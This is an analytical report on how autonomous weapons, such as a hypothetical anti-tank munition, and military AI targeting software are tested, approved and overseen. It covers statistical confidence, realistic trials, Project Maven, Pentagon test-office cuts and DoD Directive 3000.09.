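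The formula also assumes that every trial is equally difficult. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates shoppers' ages, but only as a rule of thumb, because some faces are harder to judge than others. Its simulated test leaves out very young and very old people because the software would almost certainly classify them correctly, so including them would inflate its score. Testing the munition on a thousand small white vans would inflate its score in the same way.

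Testing an autonomous weapon in clear air, however many times, cannot establish how reliable it is in fog. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists some of the conditions that can vary, including sun angle, snow, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders and the enemy's actions, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations. Repeating a test many times under one combination measures only how consistently the system performs under that combination.

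A test result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, engineers who train a model several times on the same data may get a different model each time. Retraining can therefore invalidate a result even if nobody intended a change. The problem is worse for software that keeps learning in use, because a test shows only how it behaved at the time. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its users might barely notice the change until the vehicle had to cross brown ground.

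After an update, testers can run thousands of old recordings through the new software in a few hours. But if the developers have seen those recordings, they may have tuned the software to them, even unintentionally. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires a set of test data that developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include unfamiliar objects. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because methods for testing them in operational conditions are not yet mature.

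Testers can also tune a system to its test when they choose the threshold. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold for age-estimation software so that no minor in the test passed as an adult, then measured how many adults the software let through without a manual check. With 60 simulated minors it let through 82 per cent of adults, and with another 600 only 71 per cent, partly because the software greatly overestimated the age of one minor in the larger group. If the munition's testers raised its threshold until no lorry passed as armour, one unusual lorry could likewise increase the number of tanks it missed. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold after the test may also make the software look more reliable than it is. Testers can avoid this by fixing the threshold on one set of vehicles and measuring the error rate on another.

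### Covering the conditions

Since nobody can try every combination of conditions, testers have to choose. In a designed experiment they change several conditions at once, but in a pattern that allows them to separate the effects. Four conditions with three settings each make 81 combinations. These nine trials include every possible pair of settings:

| Trial | Weather | Ground | Light | Surface of the vehicle |
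|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Field | Noon | Bare |
| 2 | Clear | Farmyard | Dusk | Muddy |
| 3 | Clear | Village edge | Night | Netted |
| 4 | Rain | Field | Dusk | Netted |
| 5 | Rain | Farmyard | Night | Bare |
| 6 | Rain | Village edge | Noon | Muddy |
| 7 | Fog | Field | Night | Muddy |
| 8 | Fog | Farmyard | Noon | Netted |
| 9 | Fog | Village edge | Dusk | Bare |

If the munition fails only in trials 7, 8 and 9, fog is the likely cause, because the ground, light and surface were different each time. Testers who changed one condition at a time would test fog only in an open field at noon, and might miss a problem with fog in a village.

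The plan can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. Suppose the software goes wrong when a wet camouflage net hangs over a vehicle in a farmyard. Trial 4 has a net in the rain, trial 5 has rain in a farmyard and trial 8 has a net in a farmyard, but no trial has all three. The testers could cover every combination of three settings with 27 trials. The number of trials grows quickly with more conditions or finer settings. Testers can also cover only the conditions they have thought of.

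Good coverage is also a poor measure of how often the weapon fails. Nine trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 28 per cent. A live testing programme with money for 60 firings therefore has to divide them between trying new conditions and repeating the most important ones.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

Simulation makes many more trials practical. The Department of Defense guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and could examine trillions of scenarios, ideally using the same software as the weapon. It recommends simulators that the government owns, so that the evaluation doesn't depend on the developer.

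Testers learn little from cases where they already know whether the software will succeed, so they can have a program search for the boundary between success and failure. Suppose the simulated munition recognises a bus when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon but takes it for an armoured carrier at 5 degrees. The program tries 17 degrees next, then narrows the range further, and repeats the search with dust on the lens or a different angle of approach. The results show the testers the conditions in which the software becomes unreliable, and they can then test the real munition in those conditions.

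A search of this kind finds failures efficiently because it concentrates on bad conditions, so the share of runs that fail is not the weapon's failure rate. If 300 of 1,000 runs in low sun and dust fail, but only one mission in 100 takes place in those conditions, these failures add about 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. This calculation depends on an estimate of how common the conditions are, which may be less certain than any of the simulator's results.

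The simulator also has to be right. The Department of Defense guidebook proposes alternating between large batches of simulated runs and a few accurate live tests under the same conditions. If the results differ, the cause is usually wrong assumptions in the simulator, which engineers then correct before repeating the simulated runs.

Under the guidebook, testers should compare the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the simulated munition detects tanks at an average of 1,500 metres and almost always within 100 metres of that. The real one has the same average, but its detections range from 900 to 2,100 metres. An engineer who checked only the average would approve a simulator that fails to reproduce the late detections, which leave an operator too little time to stop a dive.

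Predictions of rare failures are the hardest to validate. If the simulator predicts one failure in 10,000 and 40 live trials produce none, the trials are consistent with the prediction. But a weapon that fails once in 50 would also complete 40 trials without failing about 45 per cent of the time. Testers learn more by trying the munition in conditions where the simulator predicts it will fail half the time. If it consistently works there, or fails where the simulator predicted it would be safe, they know the simulator is wrong. If it fails as often as predicted, they have some reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, but not in very different conditions that haven't been tested.

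### Giving credit for earlier evidence

A live test is rarely the only evidence about a weapon. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, criticises Kalra and Paddock's calculation on these grounds. Engineers take many precautions when they build a self-driving car, so the more realistic question is how much the test miles add to their existing confidence. The simple formula is still a useful check because it assumes that nothing changes between the test and real use. A claim that fails even under this generous assumption is certainly too bold.

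Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose engineers know from earlier work that the software is either good, with one failure in 10,000, or bad, with one in 100, and they put the chance that it is bad at 10 per cent. Good software has a 98 per cent chance of getting through 200 trials without a failure, and bad software has a 13 per cent chance. After 200 clean trials, the chance that the software is bad is therefore

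(0.10 × 0.13) / (0.10 × 0.13 + 0.90 × 0.98), or about 1.5 per cent.

A sceptic who began by putting the chance at 50 per cent would still put it at 12 per cent after the same 200 trials. The trials lowered both estimates, but the two people could still disagree about whether to field the weapon. A manufacturer has an interest in starting with the optimistic figure.

One safeguard is to have assessors state only a limited belief, such as being 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below a certain figure, and to make cautious assumptions about the rest in the calculation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. Good development practice can support the starting belief, and failure-free simulation can strengthen it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests a similar calculation for a new version of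 the software, which would allow some credit for tests of the old one. How much credit is fair depends on what changed. The old tests should keep almost all their credit after a correction to the map display, but could lose nearly all of it if the classifier is retrained.

Experience in service can also count as evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an airliner might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while all the aircraft of that type may make hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime. The tests cannot justify confidence in all those flights, but they only have to justify the first six months with a small fleet, whose safe flights then help to justify the next six. An army could likewise start by using a few munitions over open desert. But evidence could build up more slowly than it does for airliners, which fly every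 day, because munitions may sit in storage for years. Flights over desert are also poor evidence of how the munitions would perform over farmland.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Statistics cannot determine whether one mistake in 2,000 is acceptable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides the case for a system into claims about what must be true of it, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Testers gather and assess the evidence, but someone outside the test organisation typically decides whether the system is acceptable. For the munition, the senior requirements officer and the approving official should agree on both the error rate and the confidence level. Showing that the error rate is no more than one in 2,000 takes 5,990 trials without a mistake at 95 per cent confidence, and about 9,200 at 99 per cent.

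Officials can judge the rate better if testers translate it into consequences. If the munition made 1,000 searches and encountered 60 large civilian vehicles and no tank in each, it would select about 30 civilian vehicles in total. If operators stopped 95 per cent of the wrong dives, it would hit one or two.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative, such as having people do the same job. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests using the standards that human operators must meet as a baseline, but warns that suitable standards may not exist. The testers might then have to measure human crews themselves, giving them the same video as the software and a realistic amount of time. If people misidentify one vehicle in 1,000 and the software one in 2,000, the testers would have to show each about 37,000 vehicles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at 95 per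 cent confidence.

If the army would otherwise use artillery, testers can compare the number of civilians each weapon would be expected to kill for every tank it destroys. They can't compare identification errors, because a shell doesn't identify anything. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not reflect how a system performs in operations. An update could improve a weapon's detection scores and still cause it to kill more people if the extra detections were all near villages.

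The third comparison is with not attacking at all. A munition that kills fewer civilians than artillery may still kill too many to justify destroying one retreating tank, and that attack would be disproportionate even if every other weapon were worse. The answer is different if the tank is about to shell a town. No official can settle this in advance with a single error rate, so a commander has to make the comparison for every mission.

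### Averages that hide disasters

Suppose the software mistakes a quarter of tracked combine harvesters for armour and makes no other errors. If one civilian vehicle in 500 in the test set is a tracked harvester, the average error rate is one in 2,000, which the specification allows. At harvest time, a commander marks out farmland where eight tracked harvesters are working. The chance that the software would mistake at least one for armour is 90 per cent.

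An average also counts hitting a van with one driver and hitting a bus with 50 passengers as equal mistakes. If one weapon kills one civilian in every 100 launches and another kills 50 at once in one launch in every 5,000, both kill an average of one civilian per 100 launches. In a trial of 300 launches, testers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the first weapon's fault but only a 6 per cent chance of seeing the second's, so they would probably report that the second weapon had a perfect record.

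Software makes such disasters more likely because every copy has the same weakness. If one gunner mistakes a type of bus for a carrier, the gunner at the next battery may not. If the software makes that mistake, 200 munitions running it might all attack that type of bus on the same day.

The specification can reduce the danger by setting a limit for each kind of vehicle as well as for the average. Proving a limit of one in 2,000 separately for each of ten kinds would take 59,900 clean trials in total, and no programme is likely to pay for that many trials using real vehicles. The testers will have to concentrate on the vehicles that look most like armour and those that carry the most people, and list the other kinds with a statement that they have proved much less about them.

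## Making the tests resemble war

In battle, an autonomous munition may have to tell a tank from a tractor in sleet, while the enemy jams its radio and its operator has been awake for twenty hours. Successful trials are evidence of how it will perform then only if some of them took place under similar conditions.

### Testing the design and testing the weapon in use

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the Pentagon's main kinds of test in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for faults in a design before production or deployment. In operational testing, the government checks whether the weapon works well enough in realistic conditions, usually using a small first batch before full production. Live-fire testing assesses how well a weapon destroys its targets and survives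 attack.

In a developmental test of the munition, an engineer might fly it over a parked tank, adjust the camera and fly it again. In the operational test, soldiers from an ordinary unit would receive the munition, its manual and an order to stop an armoured column before dawn, with no engineers present. The engineer is better placed to find out why the software missed a tank, but the soldiers may discover that nobody in a cold trench can read the warning on the display.

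If they discover this after the factory has made 500 displays, the repair is expensive, so developers have good reason to include battlefield conditions in earlier tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also recommends that testers join while developers are still training the software and help write requirements that a practical test could check.

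A realistic plan adds one difficulty after another until all of them are present at once.

### Unfamiliar ground and weather

The testers start with ground and weather that differ from the training images. A detection rate that drops from one place to the next is the most obvious sign of trouble, but the munition can also fail when the rate stays the same. Suppose it flies at 30 metres a second and recognises tanks 1,500 metres away in clear air but only 450 metres away in sleet. It might still find every tank, but the operator would get at most 15 seconds of video instead of the required 20. The testers therefore have to record the distance of each detection as well as whether it happened.

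Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, had severe problems of this kind. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, describes them in a 2026 book. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets.

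Those failures are in the past, and engineers could fix at least some of them. Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that American staff gathered more satellite images of Ukraine and had suppliers retrain the algorithms overnight. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that by May 2022 an American corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians with the help of Maven.

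In the summer of 2025, developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that software adapted from Maven could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But in March 2026 Manson said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones it was meant for. She attributed this partly to late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to different aircraft, so unfamiliar surroundings were not the only cause.

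All these accounts depend on Manson's reporting, and the review does not define "success" in its figures of 70 and 30 per cent. Maven also only proposes targets and leaves the attacks to people. The figures are a good reason to test the munition in every region where the army might use it, but not a basis for predicting how far the munition's performance would fall.

### Traffic, wrecks and look-alikes

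Next, the testers fill the test ground with things found in a farming district at war, such as tractors, tracked harvesters, buses, an armoured ambulance and burnt-out tanks. They use unarmed munitions, remote-controlled vehicles and heated dummies because a mistake during the test could hurt someone.

Wrong dives should be rare, so testers learn more if they record the software's score for every object it detects. Suppose 40 passes over harvesters produce no dive. The harvesters may still have scored between 0.74 and 0.79, just under the threshold of 0.8, while lorries scored about 0.2. A little dust on the lens might then raise a harvester's score enough to trigger a dive.

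A dive on a real tank can also be a failure. If a cart full of dummies reaches the tank after the dive begins, the software has identified its target correctly but the strike would have killed everyone on the cart. If the tank is a wreck, the munition might kill people who had come to help the crew or collect scrap. Both would count as successes in a test that recorded only whether the munition hit a tank. Testers therefore have to record the condition of the target, who was close to it at the start of the dive and at impact, and what the operator's screen showed in between.

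### An opponent who adapts

The US Army developed its Maven targeting system through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes as a success for frontline users and technology companies. In the first exercise, in late 2020, teams used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That was a reasonable first step, but in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy, and identifying it as a target would be an error.

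Testers need an opposing team that wants to defeat the munition and can choose its own methods. The team should have a munition to take apart beforehand, because an enemy would collect any that landed without exploding. It might park tanks in barns, warm decoys with stoves or cover a tank with the canvas top of a lorry. It should also try to make the munition attack a bus, because an enemy could gain if the world blamed civilian deaths on the army that used it.

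The opponent may also attack the software. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires live-fire tests to include attempts to corrupt a system's training data, query the system for information, extract information from it and deceive it in use.

If the opposing team learns to counter the munition, the munition's hit rate falls over the course of the test. Suppose eight of its ten dives hit real tanks on Monday, but only two of ten do on Friday. The average is 50 per cent, but Friday's 20 per cent is a better guide to a long war, because by then the opposing team has learned how the munition works. Testers would miss this decline if they made the opposing team follow the same script every day.

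### A radio link that half works

Most testers would think to switch off the radio link and check that the munition begins no new dive after three seconds without a signal. A weak or partly jammed link is harder to handle. If a fragment of signal gets through every two and a half seconds, it resets the clock each time, and the munition never registers the link as lost. But the operator sees only a series of still pictures and cannot tell whether the vehicle has turned into a village.

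The munition's log would show a working link throughout the flight. To find the fault, testers have to record the operator's screen and compare the recording with the log, using a common clock. The engineers could then require a minimum frame rate before the munition can dive.

False satellite signals can leave even less trace of an error in the munition's log. If the opponent uses them to shift the munition's estimate of its position by 400 metres, the log will show it staying inside the marked area while it searches the next village. Only radar or cameras on the ground would reveal the error, so the testers need to track the munition without relying on its own navigation.

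### Operators at the end of a shift

The tests should be run with soldiers like those who will use the munition at the controls, not the manufacturer's demonstration crew. Some trials should come at the end of a twelve-hour night shift, with radio calls to answer and no warning about which dives are wrong. When suggestions arrive quickly, operators can start checking them merely out of habit. Kraus reports that one officer who worked with Maven described approving its detections "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

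For each part of the shift, testers need to measure the share of wrong dives that operators stop and the share of right dives that they stop. An operator who stops every dive will spare every bus but make the weapon useless. If operators stop 19 of 20 wrong dives in their first two hours and 12 of 20 in their last two, they meet the requirement of 95 in 100 only while they are fresh. The army could fix this with shorter shifts, which would cost less than new software.

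Deciding how many wrong dives to plant is hard. If half the dives are wrong, operators will stay more suspicious than they might in a real war. If one in 2,000 is wrong, the test will take too long. With one in 20, a shift of 60 dives would contain three wrong ones. Testers need 59 correct stops in a row to support the 95 per cent figure, which would take about 20 shifts. Even that result might overstate how well the operators would do in war, since real errors should be rarer and more surprising.

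The Department of Defense manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether users notice and respond to unexpected behaviour. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the department acknowledges that its measures for teams of people and machines are not yet comprehensive or mature.

### Several munitions at once

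An operator who can judge one dive in 20 seconds may not be able to judge two at once. If one person supervises six munitions, and each needs one 20-second check at a random time during a 40-minute search, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least two checks will overlap. Overlaps would be far more common in battle, because tanks tend to arrive together.

Munitions can also interfere with each other. Two may dive on the same tank, and the second may arrive as medics reach the wreck. If they share sightings, one munition that misidentifies a bus may lead the others to search the same road. Each munition could pass its own tests without revealing any of this. Testers therefore have to merge the logs of all the munitions, the operators and any nearby friendly aircraft. The manual requires them to look for such "emergent" behaviour, which arises without being programmed when parts of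 a system interact.

The results of the whole plan might look like this. The figures are invented, and 20 working tanks enter the area at each stage.

| Conditions | Working tanks hit | Wrong dives begun | Wrong dives stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, empty ground | 15 | 0 | None to stop |
| With snow and low sun | 11 | 0 | None to stop |
| With farm traffic and wrecks | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| With an opponent using nets and decoys | 6 | 9 | 7 |
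| With jamming | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| With operators at the end of a night shift | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| With four munitions for each operator | 3 | 8 | 1 |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the results in the first row, and a commander who relied on them would expect five times as many hits as in the last row. The number of wrong dives falls when the jamming begins because the munition often has no link and so makes fewer dives, not because the software has become better at recognising tanks. A difference of one or two tanks between rows could be chance, so the testers should repeat the stages, and the last one most often because it is the closest to war.

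### What American rules require

The Department of Defense manual, which took effect in December 2024, applies to every part of the department that buys AI-enabled or autonomous systems. It requires operational testers to evaluate the software together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. Their plans must identify conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits. Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to stage, so testers must also combine live trials with simulation. For the munition, they might fly a real aircraft over an empty field while a computer adds a school bus to its video.

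The February 2025 guidebook covers the developmental tests. GAO points out that programmes must follow the department's test policies but may generally ignore its guidance. So a munition project can decline the guidebook's advice to involve testers from the start, but it has to follow the manual.

The manual leaves the test organisations to decide how much realism makes a test adequate, and suggests measuring how closely the test data match the place where forces will use the system. That flexibility is sensible for a rule that has to cover both submarines and small drones, but it also means that someone has to be able to reject a weak plan. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, is largely responsible for doing so for the programmes on its oversight list, and it also approves exceptions to the manual.

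GAO compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed computer models of the product and regularly ask users for feedback. In December 2025, GAO reported that these practices were largely missing from the rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

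### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

By then the test office had lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support within a week. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

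The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them.

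A second GAO report titled *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on too many programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor's work stopped. GAO's figures show that the land warfare team, which would probably oversee a munition like this one, went from 19 authorised posts to four and had five in January 2026. The office also lacked some of the expertise in electronic warfare that it would need to judge whether the jamming in a test was realistic.

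Members of the congressional armed services committees want Hegseth to reverse the cuts, which they called "costly and reckless" in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They also complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, and that the department had not yet acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

The evidence of harm is still limited. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Much of the evidence came from the office's own staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in getting their colleagues back. But a smaller office is also less likely to discover such a case.

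Hegseth's best argument is that delay can also kill soldiers. He said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Pentagon's largest programmes take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, so his impatience is understandable. But GAO traces many of the delays that appear during testing to plans that were unrealistic from the start. If that is right, removing testers will speed up programmes less than he hopes. Accepting more acquisition risk is also harder to defend for an autonomous weapon, because some of that risk falls on civilians who gain nothing from its early arrival.

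### Testers who can report bad news

According to Senator Warren's office, Congress created the test office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly in tests. Its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so a programme manager cannot easily hide a bad result. Hegseth's order left the office with at most one senior executive. According to Military Times, the senior deputies it lost ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped when they had to tell the armed services that a weapon was not ready.

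The munition's testers should be independent enough to choose the test conditions, keep some of the test data from the developers and report a failure without the project's permission. Their budget should be separate from the project's, because a manager who has run out of money will be tempted to cancel the winter trial. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, responsibility for safety moves from users towards designers, developers and testers when a machine acts without human control. Testers therefore need to be able to refuse to sign a weak report.

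Involving testers early can weaken this independence. A tester who has spent two years helping engineers write the requirements may be reluctant to conclude that the weapon does not work. An army can limit the problem by using different people for the final operational test. It should give them everything the first group learned, so that they do not repeat the same trials and run out of time for harder ones.

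### What a test range cannot reproduce

No army will test a weapon by firing live munitions among civilians, or shoot at its own operators to study fear. Safety officers may also limit how long soldiers can go without sleep. Simulated traffic avoids some of the danger, but the software might recognise a computer-generated bus more or less easily than a real one, and operators may behave differently when they know that no one can die.

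Cost limits the number of trials, especially those with many vehicles. An army that cannot afford to test with an armoured column may use two tanks and assume that ten would look much the same. Jamming can disrupt airliners and telephones far beyond the test range, so testers may have to use it at low power or in short bursts. Such a test might never produce the kind of intermittent signal that defeats the three-second rule.

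Realistic tests are also hard to keep secret. If the opposing team uses the best decoys it knows, foreign satellites may see them. But if the army classifies the results, commanders without clearance may never learn which decoys worked. The testers could give these commanders a short unclassified limit, such as "do not use against vehicles near barns", without explaining how they discovered it.

Tests also cannot reproduce an enemy nobody has imagined. The people who trained Maven presumably knew that tanks could lose their turrets, but the algorithms still struggled with such tanks in Ukraine. Leaving the last few days of a trial unplanned would help a little, because the opposing team could try whatever it has thought of since the start.

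### Learning from combat

In combat, unlike on a test range, the enemy is trying to survive, the wrecks are real, the jamming changes from week to week and the operators are frightened. Use in combat revealed Maven's trouble with snow and broken tanks. The US has also used the war in Ukraine to try out autonomous weapons. Bateman and Manson discuss Goalkeeper, an aerial drone that can take off from a ship, and Whiplash, a programme to turn jet skis into weapons. According to Manson, the CIA helped to bring early versions of Goalkeeper to the region, and Whiplash was tested on the Black Sea.

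Ukraine may have good reasons to accept such trials. A country under invasion can gain from a weapon that works only half the time, and its soldiers may be in more danger without it. But the risk falls mainly on those soldiers and on civilians near the front, while developers abroad keep much of the knowledge. Nobody can ask each villager for consent, as a doctor would before testing a drug. Commanders should at least be able to justify every launch by its military purpose, without counting the data it might produce. Attacking a doubtful target only to see what the software does makes the people nearby test subjects.

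An army's lessons from one war may also not apply to another. The munition might become very good at finding Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields and still fail in a jungle. Planners told Manson they would tolerate more mistakes at sea because civilian ships would have had time to leave the area. That assumption needs separate evidence, which a land war cannot provide.

Combat records are hard to check even for the armies that keep them. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions that may attack without a radio link. Sixty send back video until impact, and 45 of those hit a military vehicle. The army could announce a success rate of 75 per cent. But it doesn't know what the other 40 hit, so the true rate could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent. Those 40 probably faced the heaviest jamming, and may have done much worse than the rest.

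The video may not show whether a vehicle was military, and investigators usually cannot inspect a wreck behind enemy lines. If engineers retrain the software every three nights, a month of strikes will mix results from about ten versions. Soldiers, manufacturers and governments all have reasons to publicise the hits. Outsiders can check very little. Even in the United States, Kraus notes, the Pentagon has for years exempted Maven from freedom of information requests, and Maven's budget is secret.

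An army can make its record of strikes more trustworthy by logging every launch before the result is known, including the software version and the commander's reason for the attack. Someone outside the unit should review a random sample of strikes, not just those with good video. If a munition disappears, the army should record the result as unknown. It should also use the record to choose the next trials on the range, where testers can repeat a suspected failure without endangering civilians.

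## Approving the weapon for use and watching it afterwards

The trials show the army how one version of the munition behaved on certain ground, in certain weather and against certain vehicles. Lawyers and senior officials then have to decide whether soldiers may use it, and under what conditions. Their decision has to last for years, during which engineers will rewrite the software and the enemy will learn to hide from the munition.

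### What the lawyer needs to know

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires member countries to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous weapon.

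A lawyer reviewing a rifle checks whether its bullets cause needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at a military target. The munition is harder to review because nobody aims it at a particular vehicle. The lawyer has to work with probabilities, and the law does not specify how low the chance of a mistake must be. Few weapons fail the review outright. Even a version of the munition that mistakes harvesters for tanks would endanger no civilians over an empty desert. The useful part of the lawyer's opinion is therefore the list of circumstances in which forces could use the weapon lawfully.

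Suppose the software made no mistakes with 5,990 large civilian vehicles in testing, which supports the specified limit of one mistake in 2,000. Only 120 of those vehicles stood in snow, so for snow alone the tests show only that the rate is below about one in 40. If the true rate were that high, a munition that encountered 60 civilian vehicles in snow and no tank during its search would have a 78 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them as a target. A lawyer who saw only the combined result in the test report might approve the munition for winter use.

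The lawyer therefore needs the results for each kind of vehicle and each condition, with the number of trials behind them. The file should also give the software version, the share of wrong dives that tired operators stopped, the traffic the army expects and the conditions the testers left out. Most lawyers will need help interpreting this, preferably from a statistician outside the project.

Software that keeps learning in use is harder to review, because the lawyer would be approving behaviour that does not exist yet. The simplest solution is to require that the software not change between reviews.

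An early review is useful even though there is little evidence to examine, because a lawyer who reads the test plan before development can ask for more trials in snow while there is still money to pay for them.

### Two approvals at the top of the Pentagon

The directive also requires a senior review for most autonomous weapons that attack rather than defend. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, it must be approved again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The main criteria differ between the two reviews.

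| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, tactics and training let them exercise it |
| Area and time | The weapon stops or asks the operator if it cannot keep an attack within the intended limits | No separate criterion |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target | No separate criterion |
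| Tests | Plans exist for realistic trials, including enemy action | Trials assess the weapon under such conditions |
| Correcting faults | No separate criterion | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram it quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate criterion | A system is in place to notice changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary review complete | Full review complete |

The criteria cover most of what the munition's designers would want an official to ask, but they set no pass mark. Before fielding, officials verify that the tests "assess" reliability, which tests can do without showing that the weapon is reliable enough. Elsewhere, the directive calls for the chance of an unintended attack to be at "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission. Someone has to choose a figure for those levels, and an official who approves the weapon without seeing one accepts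 whatever level the project achieved.

Formal development also starts late, when engineers have already finished a preliminary design and may have spent years on the sensors. The definition of fielding covers prototypes, so if a unit takes an experimental munition into real operations, the army has fielded it and needs the second approval.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though they still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary approval process.

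| Exempt weapon | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on a tank the operator picked |
| Supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or staffed bases from sudden or mass attacks by objects | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from objects | A gun that protects a robot boat from drones |
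| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects | A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link |

The exemptions make sense for weapons that fire at missiles or drones and have only seconds to react. But exemption depends on a weapon's purpose, not its record, so a supervised air-defence battery like the one that shot down the Tornado would probably be exempt, even though that accident killed two people.

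The munition searches for and attacks tanks, so it needs both approvals. Its manager could avoid them by removing the autonomous mode and having an operator choose every tank. A promise not to use the mode would not be enough, because the directive counts a weapon with both autonomous and operator-controlled modes as autonomous. A commander who later wants to use an exempt weapon in another way needs specific approval first.

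In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and its three signatures. The waiver covers only that review, so on paper the rules on testing and legal review still apply.

Outsiders cannot tell how well any of this works. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had needed the senior review, and Breaking Defense (2023) noted that either no project had met the criteria or officials had waived them. After the 2023 revision, an official told campaigners he could not comment on individual weapons, and Human Rights Watch asked who decides whether a weapon needs a review. In practice the decision seems to begin with the service that wants the weapon, which has to document any claim to an exemption and can ask a Pentagon working group for advice. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department was still saying little about how it applies the directive.

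### Conditions a soldier can apply

Officials can approve a weapon with conditions. For the munition, they might set a condition for each weakness in the test report and state what would allow that condition to be lifted.

| What the tests showed | Condition | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Only 120 civilian vehicles in snow | No launches over snow | More trials in snow |
| The software confuses tracked harvesters with armour | No launches over farmland during harvest | A new version that passes trials with harvesters |
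| Operators miss wrong dives late in a shift | No operator may supervise a launch after eight hours on duty | Trials with a better display or more rest |
| Nobody tried several munitions at once | One munition for each operator | Trials with several |
| The opposing team learned to fool it within a week | The approval lapses after six months | A new trial against current decoys |

If the unit has a scout, "No launch if a scout has counted more than five lorries or buses in the last hour" is a better condition than "Avoid heavy civilian traffic", because a commander under pressure can decide that almost any traffic is light. Engineers can build some conditions into the launch software, which could prevent the munition from being armed after the expiry date. Commanders have to apply the rest, and can do so only if they are told the limits in terms they can use.

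### When an update needs new tests

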